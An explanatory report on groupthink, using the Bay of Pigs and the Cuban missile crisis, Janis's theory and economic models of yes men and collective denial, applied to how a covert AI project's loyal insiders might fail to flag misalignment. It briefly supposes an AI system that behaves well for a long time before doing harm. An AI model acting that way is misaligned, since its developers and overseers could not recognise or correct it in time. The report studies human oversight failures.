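# Groupthink and suppressed dissent in small groups chosen for loyalty

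## The Bay of Pigs decision and the terms used here

Groupthink is the American psychologist Irving Janis's term for what happens when members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop appraising alternatives realistically. Janis developed the idea in the early 1970s by studying American foreign policy disasters, including the invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961. President Kennedy approved that invasion with a small circle of very able advisers around him. Janis thought that closeness makes members suppress their doubts. Other researchers think doubters keep quiet because they would be worse off if they spoke, and some sceptics attribute such failures only to politics, routine and error.

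This dispute now bears on artificial intelligence. A covert AI project is an effort to build or use advanced AI that its leaders hide from outsiders and from most of their own organisation. The few people inside would have to spot misalignment by themselves. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims or breaches limits contrary to its developers' intentions. Nobody has run an experiment on such a project, so predictions of how one would behave have to draw on laboratory groups and history. The Bay of Pigs is a good place to start because several of the doubters put their doubts in writing beforehand, and two official inquiries examined the failure within months.

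In this report, the decision group is the few people who jointly make or approve a decision, not the organisation around them. Dissent is disagreement that someone expresses to the people deciding. Self-censorship is keeping a doubt to oneself without having been told to. A warning sign is an observation, available before the harm, that should raise the estimated chance of serious error. It must be available beforehand because hindsight makes many things look like warnings that nobody could have recognised at the time.

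A warning does good only if somebody notices the danger and reports it, and the people with the power to decide believe the report and act on it. Failures at these four steps need different remedies. For example, urging people to speak up does not help if nobody was in a position to notice the danger.

### The plan Kennedy inherited

In 1960 President Eisenhower authorised the CIA to recruit and train Cuban exiles and infiltrate them into Cuba to start a revolt against Fidel Castro. The budget rose from $4.4 million to $45 million by the time of the invasion, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that obtains and publishes secret government records. The plan also grew. In the autumn of 1960, CIA officers envisaged a strike force that would help a failing rebellion, as Michael Warner recounts in *The CIA's Internal Probe of the Bay of Pigs Affair* (1998).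 By the following spring there was no rebellion left to help, so the landing had to start one.

Eisenhower briefed Kennedy on 19 January 1961, the day before the inauguration, and recommended that he continue the effort and speed it up, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*. At that stage the planners favoured a landing near Trinidad, a town on the south coast with a port, an anti-Castro population and the Escambray Mountains behind it. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, noted in a report now in the National Archives that tanks and artillery would be useless in the mountains and that 600 to 1,000 guerrillas were already fighting in the area. If the landing failed, the exiles could join them. According to a chronology reposted by the A-Mark Foundation, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Kennedy in a February memo that the CIA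 and the Defense Department thought the invaders would, at worst, get into the mountains.

Kennedy worried that a landing at Trinidad would reveal American involvement. He gave the CIA four days to find another site, and about a month before the invasion it moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs. The CIA's own account, *The Bay of Pigs Invasion*, acknowledges that the new site was 50 miles from the Escambray Mountains, through hostile territory, and surrounded by the largest swamp in Cuba. Few civilians lived near enough to join an uprising, even if they had wanted to.

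So the move damaged both the escape route and the revolt, and the decision group does not seem to have grasped either loss. According to Hazlitt's *One of the Most Ridiculous Things That Has Ever Occurred*, Richard Bissell, the CIA's head of covert operations and the plan's main sponsor, later admitted that the planners had "rather lightheartedly assumed" that the men could still reach the mountains, and that this left Kennedy with the impression of a tolerable fallback. The military review was also limited. When the later inquiry asked whether the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ever acted on the new plan, the answer was that a general had advised them of the change. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* of that session reports that someone present said there had been "no plan—only concepts" at this stage.

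### Where each doubt stopped

The group came closest to a debate at the State Department on the evening of 4 April. Kennedy had invited Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who was not part of the decision group. General David Gray's notes, later printed in the State Department's documentary history of the period, record that Fulbright spoke against the plan. Janis writes in an early draft of *Groupthink* that when Fulbright finished, the President moved to another item without asking for reactions. Fulbright had noticed the danger and reported it to the people making the decision, but his warning stopped at the third step, and nobody had to explain why they did not believe it.

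According to Gray's notes, Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, also expressed opposition that evening, so the room was not as silent as it is usually described. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, approved of the general concept, and so did Thomas Mann, the State Department's senior official for Latin America. Mann's approval is surprising because he had earlier advised Rusk, in his *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs*, that if force became necessary the country would be far better off using it openly. Two days later Kennedy asked Rusk directly about the plan, and Rusk answered that it was as good as could be devised.

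Rusk and Mann may have kept their doubts to themselves. But the plan had changed since Mann wrote, and a person can think a plan is as good as could be devised and still think it a bad idea. Gray wrote his summary on 9 May, after the defeat, and it is too brief to show whether the two men held back.

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, left a fuller written record. In a February *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant*, he told Kennedy that the world would attribute any action to the United States, however well it was disguised. Kennedy asked for his opinion again after the 4 April meeting. By his own account, Schlesinger gave a disordered answer, and he sent a better one the next day. He opposed the landing because he thought Castro was probably too strong for a single landing to topple, found the evidence for an uprising inconclusive, and expected growing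 pressure to send in the Marines.

That memo is milder than its reputation. Schlesinger conceded that he found the arguments for going ahead very weighty, and he judged the risks of the operation only slightly greater than the risks of abandoning it. He said little in the meetings and later reproached himself bitterly for his silence. Janis reports that when the President called for each man's vote, he passed over Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew. By 10 April Schlesinger was writing to Kennedy about how to limit the diplomatic damage. Robert Kennedy, the President's brother and Attorney General, took him aside at a birthday party, heard his reasons, said the President had made up his mind, and told him, "Don't push it any further." Schlesinger's doubts therefore reached the President, the one man who could cancel the invasion, but were never properly aired in the group. The President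 may have thought them unfounded, or found them credible and gone ahead anyway. The second is easy to imagine, since Schlesinger himself thought the risks were nearly equal.

Chester Bowles, Rusk's deputy, learned the details while Rusk was away. On 31 March, in his *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State* (1961), he told Rusk that he found the plan profoundly disturbing. He wrote that the people who knew it best seemed to put its chances at no more than one in three, and that the government should not proceed "simply because we are wound up and cannot stop". Edward R. Murrow, who ran the government's overseas information agency, and Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, also objected. Rusk shared at least some of the doubt, but according to Janis he never passed these warnings on to the group, so they stopped at the second step.

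Inside the CIA, some warnings never reached the first step. Warner describes the findings of a six-month internal inquiry by Lyman Kirkpatrick, the agency's inspector general. The branch that ran the operation had a foreign intelligence section but set up a separate intelligence unit under the paramilitary planners. The analysts in that unit became so absorbed in the invasion that their judgement suffered. The older section could not check their work because it did not see all the sources and did not know about the invasion plan. This led the branch to conclude that a landing would trigger an uprising. Kirkpatrick found that the CIA had no intelligence evidence that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join in. Yet the Joint Chiefs had told McNamara early on that the plan's success depended on local support and that somebody should keep that support under continuous review. Their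 evaluation is printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*.

The historian Piero Gleijeses, whose reading Warner largely accepts, argues that Kennedy's people believed the exiles could escape into the countryside and fight on as guerrillas. CIA officials said they believed this too, but they tacitly assumed that Kennedy would send in American troops before he let the brigade be defeated. A direct question from either side would have exposed the misunderstanding, but the way the group worked made it easy not to ask. The inquiry that General Maxwell Taylor led for Kennedy reported, in its *Memorandum No. 2 From the Cuba Study Group to President Kennedy* (1961), that senior officials had met ad hoc, without considering written operational plans or arranging to record their decisions.

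### What happened to the landing force

On 15 April exile pilots bombed Castro's airfields in aircraft disguised as his own. The cover story that the pilots were defectors was exposed as false at the United Nations, where the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, had defended it in good faith because he knew nothing of the operation. Castro arrested thousands of potential dissidents, which ended any chance there had been of an uprising.

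Late the next evening Kennedy cancelled the second air strike, due at dawn. Hawkins wanted the CIA to insist that the President reverse the order, but Bissell and the agency's deputy director, General Charles Cabell, did not. This was another warning that stopped at the second step, this time because the operation's own sponsors did not press it. Taylor's group later faulted the failure to explain the probable military consequences to the President with proper force.

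The CIA had recruited about 1,400 exiles for the brigade, which landed on 17 April. By half past nine that morning Castro's surviving aircraft had knocked out two freighters, one carrying ten days of reserve ammunition, and the remaining ships put out to sea. The men ran short of ammunition and surrendered on the afternoon of 19 April. More than three-quarters of the brigade ended up in Cuban prisons.

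How much credit the doubters deserve depends partly on whether cancelling the air strike lost the battle. Tracy Barnes, Bissell's assistant, argued in a formal reply to Kirkpatrick that the plan never had a real chance without the strike. Taylor and Kirkpatrick both concluded that the brigade could not have held its 40-mile beachhead much longer even with control of the air. CIA planners had known that as many as 13,500 regular troops could reach the beachhead within 12 hours. Taylor and Kirkpatrick's view is more persuasive, and it supports Bowles's judgment that the odds were poor. However, Fulbright and Schlesinger mostly feared disgrace and entanglement, and none of the doubters' memos discussed ammunition ships.

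Kennedy accepted the resignations of Bissell and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that at a National Security Council meeting soon afterwards, Robert Kennedy, who had told Schlesinger not to push his objections, fiercely criticised the advice his brother had received. Kirkpatrick's report did not circulate widely, and Dulles's successor, John McCone, burned most of the 20 copies.

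### The missile crisis group of October 1962

Eighteen months later, much the same circle faced a second Cuban emergency when American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites on the island. Kennedy called together a small group that became known as ExComm, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Its members included Rusk, McNamara, Bundy and Robert Kennedy, and it worked in secret for the first week. Many members leaned at first towards an air strike, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

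By the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had changed how his advisers deliberated. Robert Kennedy recalled in his memoir *Thirteen Days* that the President stayed away from some sessions so that people would talk more freely, and that members split into groups, wrote up the rival courses of action and then criticised one another's papers. Outsiders also joined the debate, including former Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who favoured an air strike. During the Bay of Pigs discussions in 1961, the President had let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt as soon as anyone raised it.

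Two cases cannot show that the change in procedure produced the better result in 1962, because too much else differed. Kennedy's advisers in 1962 remembered the Bay of Pigs, and they had not been handed a nearly finished plan with the CIA's prestige behind it and a brigade waiting in Guatemala. Their main evidence was a set of photographs, whereas the 1961 group had relied on a guess about how Cubans would react to a landing. The prospect of nuclear war also gave them strong reason to be careful. Kennedy changed several procedures at once, so even if procedure mattered, the two cases cannot show which change made the difference.

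The good outcome is weak evidence that ExComm decided well. It depended as much on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, as on ExComm, whose members did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy also helped to end the crisis by privately promising to remove American missiles from Turkey, a promise he concealed from most of the group. The two cases do support a weaker claim, that a small, secret group with largely familiar members does not necessarily decide badly.

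### Alike, but not chosen for loyalty

Members of a homogeneous group share background, beliefs or initial preferences, and it matters which of these is meant. Kennedy's advisers had similar backgrounds, and Janis emphasizes how amiable they were together. Their initial preferences were less uniform, as became clear on the evening of 4 April.

Loyalty screening means choosing, keeping or promoting people for their allegiance to a leader or cause. Kennedy trusted his brother above anyone, but he had not chosen the rest of the group for personal loyalty, as an autocrat might. Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, were holdovers from the Eisenhower administration. Kennedy had barely known Rusk before appointing him, and he invited a senator he knew opposed the plan to address the meeting. A dissenter in 1961 risked being snubbed and possibly losing his career,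 which was far less than Stalin's ministers risked. The episode therefore shows that warnings can fail without loyalty screening, but it doesn't show how much worse a screened group would do.

The secret was also poorly kept. American newspapers had reported the preparations before the landing, and people at the edge of the circle, such as Fulbright and Bowles, knew enough to object. If a covert AI project kept its secret better, the outsiders best placed to object would not know enough to do so.

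## Janis's view: closeness makes members suppress their doubts

Before Janis wrote about presidents, he studied air crews, infantry platoons and other close groups. One was a group of smokers who met to help each other quit. According to *Summary of Irving Janis' Analysis of Foreign Policy Case Studies*, the members began pressing one another to accept that smoking was highly addictive and that hardly anyone could stop. Presumably no member had the power to punish another. Janis concluded that they cared more about keeping the group going than about quitting, since people who had quit would have no reason to meet. When he later read about the Bay of Pigs, he thought he recognised the same behaviour.

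In psychology, cohesion is the strength of members' attachment to a group, whether it comes from liking one another, pride in belonging or commitment to the task. Janis mostly wrote about amiability and team spirit. He never specified which aspects of cohesion mattered, as Rose points out in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011), and later researchers have measured several different things as cohesion.

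### Silence without threats

Janis argued that members of a close group keep quiet because of their closeness, rather than because they fear the others' anger. Earlier studies had found that people show less open conformity as they feel more accepted by a group, because they no longer expect the others to punish them for annoying the leader or a colleague. If fear were the only reason for silence, the closest groups would argue the most.

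Janis thought that a different pressure grows as the fear shrinks. Members who value the group adopt its norms as their own, and these often include standing by policies the group has already chosen. Each member feels an inner compulsion to avoid disunity, which inclines him to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound. He softens his criticism even in his own thoughts. By the time the meeting starts, he may have no doubts left, or only one that seems too small to mention.

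Janis thought members suppress their doubts because doing so makes them feel better. People who share responsibility for a grave decision are prone to anxiety and guilt, and they can relieve both by reassuring each other. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, connect this idea to Janis's work with the psychologist Leon Mann on how people cope with stressful choices. People under such stress often stop looking for options, misread warnings and find reasons not to worry. Janis and Mann called this defensive avoidance and regarded groupthink as its collective form.

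Apparent agreement then encourages further agreement. If several able people reach the same view separately, each has good reason to become more confident. But if each is taking the others' silence for assent, the agreement of five people may be no better evidence than one person's opinion. They are unlikely to find this out, because discussing their differences openly would take away the reassurance of agreement. So Janis can explain how intelligent and conscientious people, with no fear for their jobs, might approve a plan that none of them had properly examined.

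Schlesinger fits this theory poorly, even though Janis relied on him heavily. He had not talked himself out of his doubts, since he wrote them down for the President the day after the meeting. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that the psychologist Clark McCauley later reviewed Janis's cases and found that some members in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions went along in public without being persuaded. In the other cases, including Pearl Harbor, McCauley thought that members had come to believe in the policy. If he is right, Janis's explanation fits Pearl Harbor better than it fits the Bay of Pigs, the case that inspired it.

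### From closeness to a bad decision

Janis thought closeness was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. He reasoned that members who feel no attachment have no valued unity to protect, so their silence must have some other cause. But he believed that every in-group has only a mild tendency towards groupthink, and that a group with well-defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry probably decides better than any of its members would alone. The norm that members of a close group adopt may be a norm of arguing, and his main example was the missile crisis group. Esser describes another example, the jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking. Two researchers found most of Janis's conditions among the jurors but none of the symptoms, and they credited the jury's methodical procedure.

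In 1972 Janis named three organisational faults that make groupthink likely in a close group:

- The group is insulated from the rest of the organisation.
- It has no tradition of impartial leadership, so it may have a directive leader, meaning one who states a preferred option early and discourages others.
- It has no norms that require a methodical procedure.

Janis lengthened the list in 1982, after studying how President Nixon and his aides covered up the White House's involvement in the Watergate burglary. He added similarity in members' backgrounds and ideology, and high stress from outside threats when members have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. He also added a temporary loss of self-esteem, which could follow from a recent failure, an overly difficult task or a choice in which every option seems morally wrong.

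According to Janis, these conditions make members strive for agreement, which an observer can recognise by eight symptoms. In two of them, members overrate the group. The first is an illusion of invulnerability. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel, the commander there, heard that the Navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. He joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu, when they were on their way to attack him. The second is an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality, which is harder to detect because the evidence is mostly what members leave unsaid. Janis suspected it at President Johnson's Tuesday lunches, where advisers chose bombing targets in North Vietnam by weighing four factors. One was civilian casualties, so the advisers could feel that they had dealt with the ethics. Janis admitted that he had little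 evidence for this.

Two more symptoms, explaining away warnings and stereotyping opponents, are signs of a closed mind. In 1964 some of Johnson's advisers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table. Someone asked what would happen if the strikes failed to do so, and was told that another four weeks would be enough. The Navy commanders in Hawaii thought of Japan as a midget that would never dare to strike a giant.

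The other four symptoms are pressures towards uniformity: self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, direct pressure on dissenters, and mindguards. A mindguard is a member who shields the leader or the group from unwelcome information, as Rusk did when he failed to pass on the objections of Bowles and others. The pressure can be friendly. James Thomson, a historian who had worked in Johnson's White House, described how the group "domesticated" its doubters. It welcomed them as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge its basic assumptions. Johnson would greet his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Tolerating dissenters on these terms can easily lead a group to believe it is open-minded when it isn't.

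Janis distinguished these symptoms from the seven defects in decision-making that follow from them. The group considers too few alternatives and too few of its own objectives. It does not re-examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider the options it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no contingency plans. Haste or laziness could produce all of these defects even in a group whose members dislike each other. Janis therefore insisted in 1989 that investigators should diagnose groupthink only when they find practically all of the symptoms, together with the conditions that cause them and the defects that result.

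### Which conditions a secret, loyal group would meet

A small, secret group of people chosen for loyalty would meet some of Janis's conditions almost by definition. Secrecy insulates the group, and loyalty screening makes its members alike in ideology, though not necessarily in background or expertise. A leader who screens for loyalty probably also tends to be directive, though someone can choose devoted followers and still want them to argue. It is harder to predict whether the group will follow methodical procedures. Fear of leaks discourages people from writing things down, but the missile crisis group spent its first week in secret and its members still criticised one another's papers.

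A group chosen for loyalty may not be cohesive in Janis's sense, because loyalty to a leader is different from attachment to one's colleagues. The psychologist Bertram Raven analysed Nixon's circle of twelve and found little team spirit. He thought the men were held together by loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to belong. Janis replied that the real decision group had only five members, and that they were on better terms during the Watergate cover-up than Raven had supposed. The political scientist Paul 't Hart examined the Iran–Contra affair, in which President Reagan's staff secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund Nicaraguan rebels. He concluded that groupthink doesn't require team spirit. In Esser's summary of his argument, strong ties to a leader produce "anticipatory compliance", in which members do what they think the leader wants. If 't Hart is right, a group chosen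 for loyalty could show every symptom on Janis's list without the closeness that Janis considered necessary.

The group might also fail to meet the conditions about stress. Members lose hope of improving on the leader's solution when the choice is urgent and every option looks bad. Engineers in a covert AI project who were unsure about a system would usually have the obvious option of testing it further before deploying it. That option would seem unavailable if they believed a rival was about to overtake them. Another condition, recent failure, might not hold either. A project whose systems kept improving would be more likely to suffer from overconfidence, which 't Hart regarded as a separate route to groupthink.

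### Procedure and outcome in 19 crises

Janis built his theory from a handful of cases he had picked himself, so it needed a broader test. In *Decision Making during International Crises* (1987), Herek, Janis and Huth examined how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 crises between 1947 and 1973. They used published histories to score each decision for the seven defects, and outside experts rated each outcome for its effect on vital American interests and on the level of international conflict. Decisions with more defects tended to have worse outcomes for American interests and were more likely to increase conflict.

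Using outside experts was sensible because it stopped the researchers from fitting the outcome ratings to their own view of the procedure, but knowing the outcome could still influence the procedure ratings. Anyone who scored Kennedy's procedure in the missile crisis would have known how the crisis ended, and people who know that a decision turned out badly tend to find fault with how it was made. Even a coder who didn't know would have been reading historians who did. Historians notice a missing contingency plan when something goes wrong, but don't write about it when a group is lucky enough not to need one. This bias would produce a link between procedural defects and bad outcomes even if procedure made no difference.

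The sources were also incomplete. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, used newer evidence to re-examine the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19. He concluded that the study had serious problems, including its criteria for judging decisions.

Even if the correlation is sound, it supports only the last step in Janis's argument, that poor procedure leads to poor outcomes. It would also fit if advisers neglected alternatives because they were afraid or rushed rather than close to one another. Very hard crises might also cause both the hurried procedure and the bad result. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) examined the same 19 crises for causes of the defects and identified biased leadership and unmethodical procedure among them, but not cohesion. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) found a similar link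 between process and outcome in 31 later decisions, in which the stress of the situation mattered very little.

### Baron's revision

In 2005 the psychologist Robert Baron proposed keeping Janis's symptoms of groupthink but replacing most of the causes. As Rose reports, Baron judged that decades of research had largely failed to support Janis's more ambitious predictions, but that groupthink occurred in a far wider range of groups than Janis had imagined. Baron proposed that three conditions are enough: members identify with the group, the group has a salient norm (a view or way of behaving that everyone can see is accepted), and members lack confidence in their own judgement. A person who is unsure looks to people like himself for guidance and infers their views from the norm. This can happen without a crisis, insulation or a directive leader. Since ordinary committees often meet all three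 conditions, the symptoms should be common.

Baron's version is easier to believe than Janis's, but it makes the symptoms much less useful as warning signs, because successful groups often show them too. Suppose that 20 of every 100 groups make a grave error, and that 18 of those 20 show the symptoms. If only 16 of the 80 successful groups also show them, as Janis might have expected, a group with the symptoms has about a 53 per cent chance of being one of the failures. If 64 of the 80 successful groups show them, the chance is only 22 per cent, barely above the 20 per cent for groups in general.

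A theory that applies to almost every group is also hard to use for comparing groups. It can support a prediction that members of a covert AI project would censor themselves, but the same prediction would hold for an open project, so it doesn't show whether the covert one would do worse. Baron's account can still help if his three conditions can be met to different degrees. Loyalty screening should make members identify more strongly with the group and make the accepted view more obvious. People working with unfamiliar AI systems would often be unsure whether an odd result meant anything, and with fewer outsiders to ask, they would depend more on their colleagues' reactions. It is therefore reasonable to expect stronger symptoms in the covert project, but we can't tell from this how much stronger they would be or how much more often the project would go wrong.

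Investigators may also lower the standard of proof. Rose describes a study of the 1999 baseball umpires' strike in which researchers found three of the eight symptoms and still concluded that groupthink was prevalent. By the standard Janis set in 1989, they should not have made the diagnosis.

### Janis's remedies and secrecy

Janis drew nine recommendations from the missile crisis and from the planning of the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. He offered them as hypotheses because he had no research showing that they worked. The right-hand column below is an assessment of how each would work in a group that hides its work from most of its organisation.

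| Remedy | Effect of secrecy |
|---|---|
| The leader asks every member to be a critical evaluator and accepts criticism of his own views | None |
| Leaders who assign the task do not state their preferences at the start | None, though loyal members may guess them |
| Several outside groups work on the same question under different leaders | Mostly rules it out |
| Members discuss the matter with trusted associates in their own units and report back | Rules it out unless the associates are in on the secret |
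| Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members | Rules it out, or limits it to experts who have passed the screening |
| At least one member plays devil's advocate | None |
| The group spends a long session on rivals' warning signals and possible intentions | Possible, but with less information |
| The group splits into subgroups under different chairmen and then compares results | Possible, if the group is large enough to split |
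| The group holds a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts | None |

Janis saw part of this problem. He said that members should consult only associates who could be trusted to follow the same security rules, and he warned that outside evaluation groups might increase the risk of leaks. He still thought that inventive executives could find ways around these problems. His advice was reasonable for a government department, which has many cleared people outside any one meeting, but a covert project has few or none.

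Secrecy therefore removes only three of the nine remedies outright, but those three rely on outsiders. A devil's advocate or a second-chance meeting can bring out a doubt that some member already has, but if no member has noticed the danger, only an outsider is likely to point it out. In 1961, for example, frankness among Kennedy's advisers could not have replaced advice from the CIA's intelligence section, which the planners had left out.

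Most of the remaining remedies also depend on the leader's willingness to use them. Secretary of State George Marshall revealed so little of his own opinion that George Kennan, who led the planning group for the Marshall Plan, learned from a newspaper that Marshall had accepted the group's recommendations. A leader who picks people for their allegiance could also withhold an opinion, but nobody in the group would be well placed to insist on it.

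## The incentive view: members keep quiet because speaking costs them

Janis was mainly interested in silence among people who had little to fear from one another, but most subordinates do have something to fear. Someone who contradicts a leader may lose influence, a promotion or a job, and may not change the decision anyway. According to the incentive view, members keep quiet because they weigh these risks against the good that speaking would do, and they would do so even in a group they disliked.

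Members can keep quiet even when the group would be better off if they spoke. Suppose five people are working on a project with a hidden flaw, and each would lose 100 units of whatever they care about if it failed. One of them notices the flaw and thinks an objection has a 5 per cent chance of changing the leader's mind, but would lose her 10 units' worth of favour. On average, objecting would save her 5 units and save the five of them 25 in total. She therefore does better by staying silent, even though the group would gain if she spoke. Attachment to her colleagues would make her more likely to object here, because if she cared about their losses as much as her own, 25 would outweigh 10.

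### Prendergast's yes men

Subordinates can have good reason to tell a boss what he already thinks, even if he wants the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast traced this to subjective performance evaluation, in which a supervisor has to judge work without an objective measure. The economist Robin Hanson gives a simple version in *Why Yes Men*. A boss needs to estimate some unknown quantity. An employee can investigate, and the harder she works, the more accurate her answer. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own. If nobody will ever learn the true answer, he can only reward her for coming close to his estimate.

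Paying a member for reporting close to the leader's own estimate works as long as she doesn't know what he thinks. They are both estimating the same thing, so careful work is her best way of getting close to his estimate. But once she has some clue to his opinion, she can earn more by moving her report towards it.

An example with invented numbers shows how far an engineer might move toward her boss's view. She tests a system and finds 40 faults per 1,000 runs, with a typical error of 5. She gathers from her boss's remarks that he expects about 10. His estimate has a typical error of 10, and her reading of his opinion has a typical error of 5.

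If she only wanted to be right, she would report 35, moving a little towards the boss because he may know something she doesn't. If she wanted to match his estimate, she would report 15. In both cases she combines her test with his remarks, giving each a weight that falls with the square of its error. When she estimates the number of faults, her test gets five times the weight of his remarks because it is a better guide to the truth. When she estimates what he thinks, his remarks get five times the weight of her test, which is a poor guide to his opinion because that opinion has errors of its own.

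The boss can't easily undo this, because even if he knew exactly how she weighted the two clues, he wouldn't know how accurately she had read him. Working backwards from her report would multiply any mistake in her reading of him by five, so he would recover her test result with a typical error of 25 instead of 5. The test would lose most of its value, even though she ran it properly and he wanted to know the answer.

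Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they then have less reason to work hard. He also expected firms facing this trade-off to centralise more decisions. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins modelled employees who compete while making investment decisions, and found that competition can also lead them to agree too much with preconceived notions.

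Other economists dispute how general the problem is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a well-designed contract can get the worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If they are right, yes men are a result of badly designed rewards, and a firm could in principle solve the problem by designing better ones. But contracts are little help in a small circle around a leader, where the main rewards are trust and access. Nobody writes those into a contract, and the leader can withdraw them without giving a reason.

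Hanson objects that a boss in Prendergast's model ought to hide his opinion until the last moment, but real bosses with yes men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Under either explanation, these bosses would want agreement more than information. This makes Prendergast's result more worrying, because he found a strong pull towards agreement without assuming that motive.

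The model also depends on nobody learning the truth later. If an engineer predicts that a system will fail a public test next week, her boss can wait and reward her if she was right. Misalignment is a harder case because a system might behave well for a long time before it does harm. Until then, her boss might not be able to tell a sound warning from a false alarm.

Rewards can discourage a warning even when the leader has no opinion. Suppose an engineer will receive a bonus of 100 if her system goes into use and works. A late test convinces her that its chance of working is only 30 per cent. If she keeps quiet, her expected bonus is still 30, but if she reports the test and the leader cancels the project, she gets nothing. The leader would have to pay her more than 30 for the bad news. But rewarding people when projects are cancelled gives them less reason to make projects succeed.

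### Bénabou's contagious denial

The engineers in these examples know the truth and hide it. In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets*, the economist Roland Bénabou (2013) models groups whose members come to believe the hopeful story themselves. They all see the same bad news, and each of them, consciously or not, either accepts it or explains it away. The model doesn't require them to like one another or want to please a boss. They also aren't copying someone who might know better, since nobody has private information.

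In the model, hopeful beliefs are valuable because people enjoy waiting for a good result and dread waiting for a disaster. Denial brings some of this enjoyment, but it also leads people to press on when they should stop.

Suppose five members each choose whether to press on with a project or stop. Pressing on takes effort, which lowers a member's own payoff by 1. Each member who presses on also raises everyone's payoff, including his own, by 2 if the project is sound, and lowers it by 2 if it is unsound. For every unit a member expects to gain or lose, he also feels a quarter of a unit of hope or dread beforehand. The members first thought the project 80 per cent likely to be sound, but now they all see evidence that it is unsound. These invented numbers satisfy Bénabou's assumptions and give the following payoffs for one member.

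| | He accepts the news | He denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The other four accept it | 0 | −0.5 |
| The other four deny it | −10 | −9.5 |

In the top row, the others have stopped. If he stops too, he gains and loses nothing. If he talks himself into optimism, he loses 1 through effort and 2 through the damage he does himself. Meanwhile, he expects a gain of 10 because he thinks everybody is continuing with a sound project, and looking forward to that gain is worth 2.5 to him. He ends up 0.5 worse off than if he had faced the facts.

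In the bottom row, the other four press on, and he loses 8 whatever he does. If he accepts the news, he also dreads that loss, which takes away another 2. If he joins in the denial, he loses a total of 10 from the project and 1 in effort, but he avoids the dread. He knows his group ignores bad news, so he can't be fully confident. He therefore falls back on the original 80 per cent, expects a gain of 6 and enjoys 1.5 of hope. Denial is now slightly better for him.

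When other people's denial will hurt a member of the group, the truth becomes more painful and the member becomes more inclined to avoid it too. Bénabou calls this principle "Mutually Assured Delusion". Each member therefore has reason to do as the others do, whether that means facing facts or denying them, so two groups of identical people with identical evidence could settle into opposite habits.

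The model gives an exact condition under which both habits can sustain themselves:

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − a)(−L)

Here q is the initial chance that the project is sound, and a is the share of a member's result that depends on his own action. H and L are what each member receives, before the cost of effort, if everybody presses on with a sound project or an unsound one, respectively. The left-hand side measures how much denial would appeal to a member even if the others' behaviour were fixed, and the right-hand side measures the harm that the others' delusions would do him. In the example, the left is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and the right is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the condition holds. The weight people put on hope must also fall in a middle range, here between about 0.21 and 0.30. Everybody faces facts below that range and is in denial above it.

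Denial doesn't spread in this way when the others' optimism does good. We can see this by changing one number in the example, so that a project in bad shape still gives everybody 2 if they all press on. No member would work on such a project for his own sake, because his own effort returns him only 0.4. But he would like the others to work on it, because the truth is then less unpleasant and he has less need to avoid it. Even if he fully trusted his own optimism, the advantage of denial would fall from 1.9 when the others accept the news to 1.5 when they deny it. He still prefers denial in this example, but not because the others are in denial. Bénabou regards this as useful group morale, because the optimists do valuable work that realists would have left undone.

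So the same cheerful culture can help a team while mistakes do little harm but endanger it once they become serious. Bénabou expects the danger to be greatest in ventures with new and complex technology, a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster, especially when members can't easily leave. A project building advanced AI fits that description well, and secrecy would make leaving harder. However, very bad news can also frighten people out of denial, depending on how closely their outcomes are linked, so the model doesn't imply that more alarming evidence of misalignment would have less effect.

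Bénabou keeps Janis's idea that cohesive groups are vulnerable, but he defines cohesion differently, as the extent to which each member's fate depends on what the others do. A group can be cohesive in this sense even if its members detest one another.

He also shows how denial can pass from a leader to subordinates. A manager in denial may make a reckless investment that leaves a worker without a job, which makes the truth much worse for the worker. One worker's excessive optimism has little effect on the manager. If this difference is large enough, workers adopt the manager's realism or denial and have almost no influence in return. A leader can then end up surrounded by sincere believers without punishing anyone.

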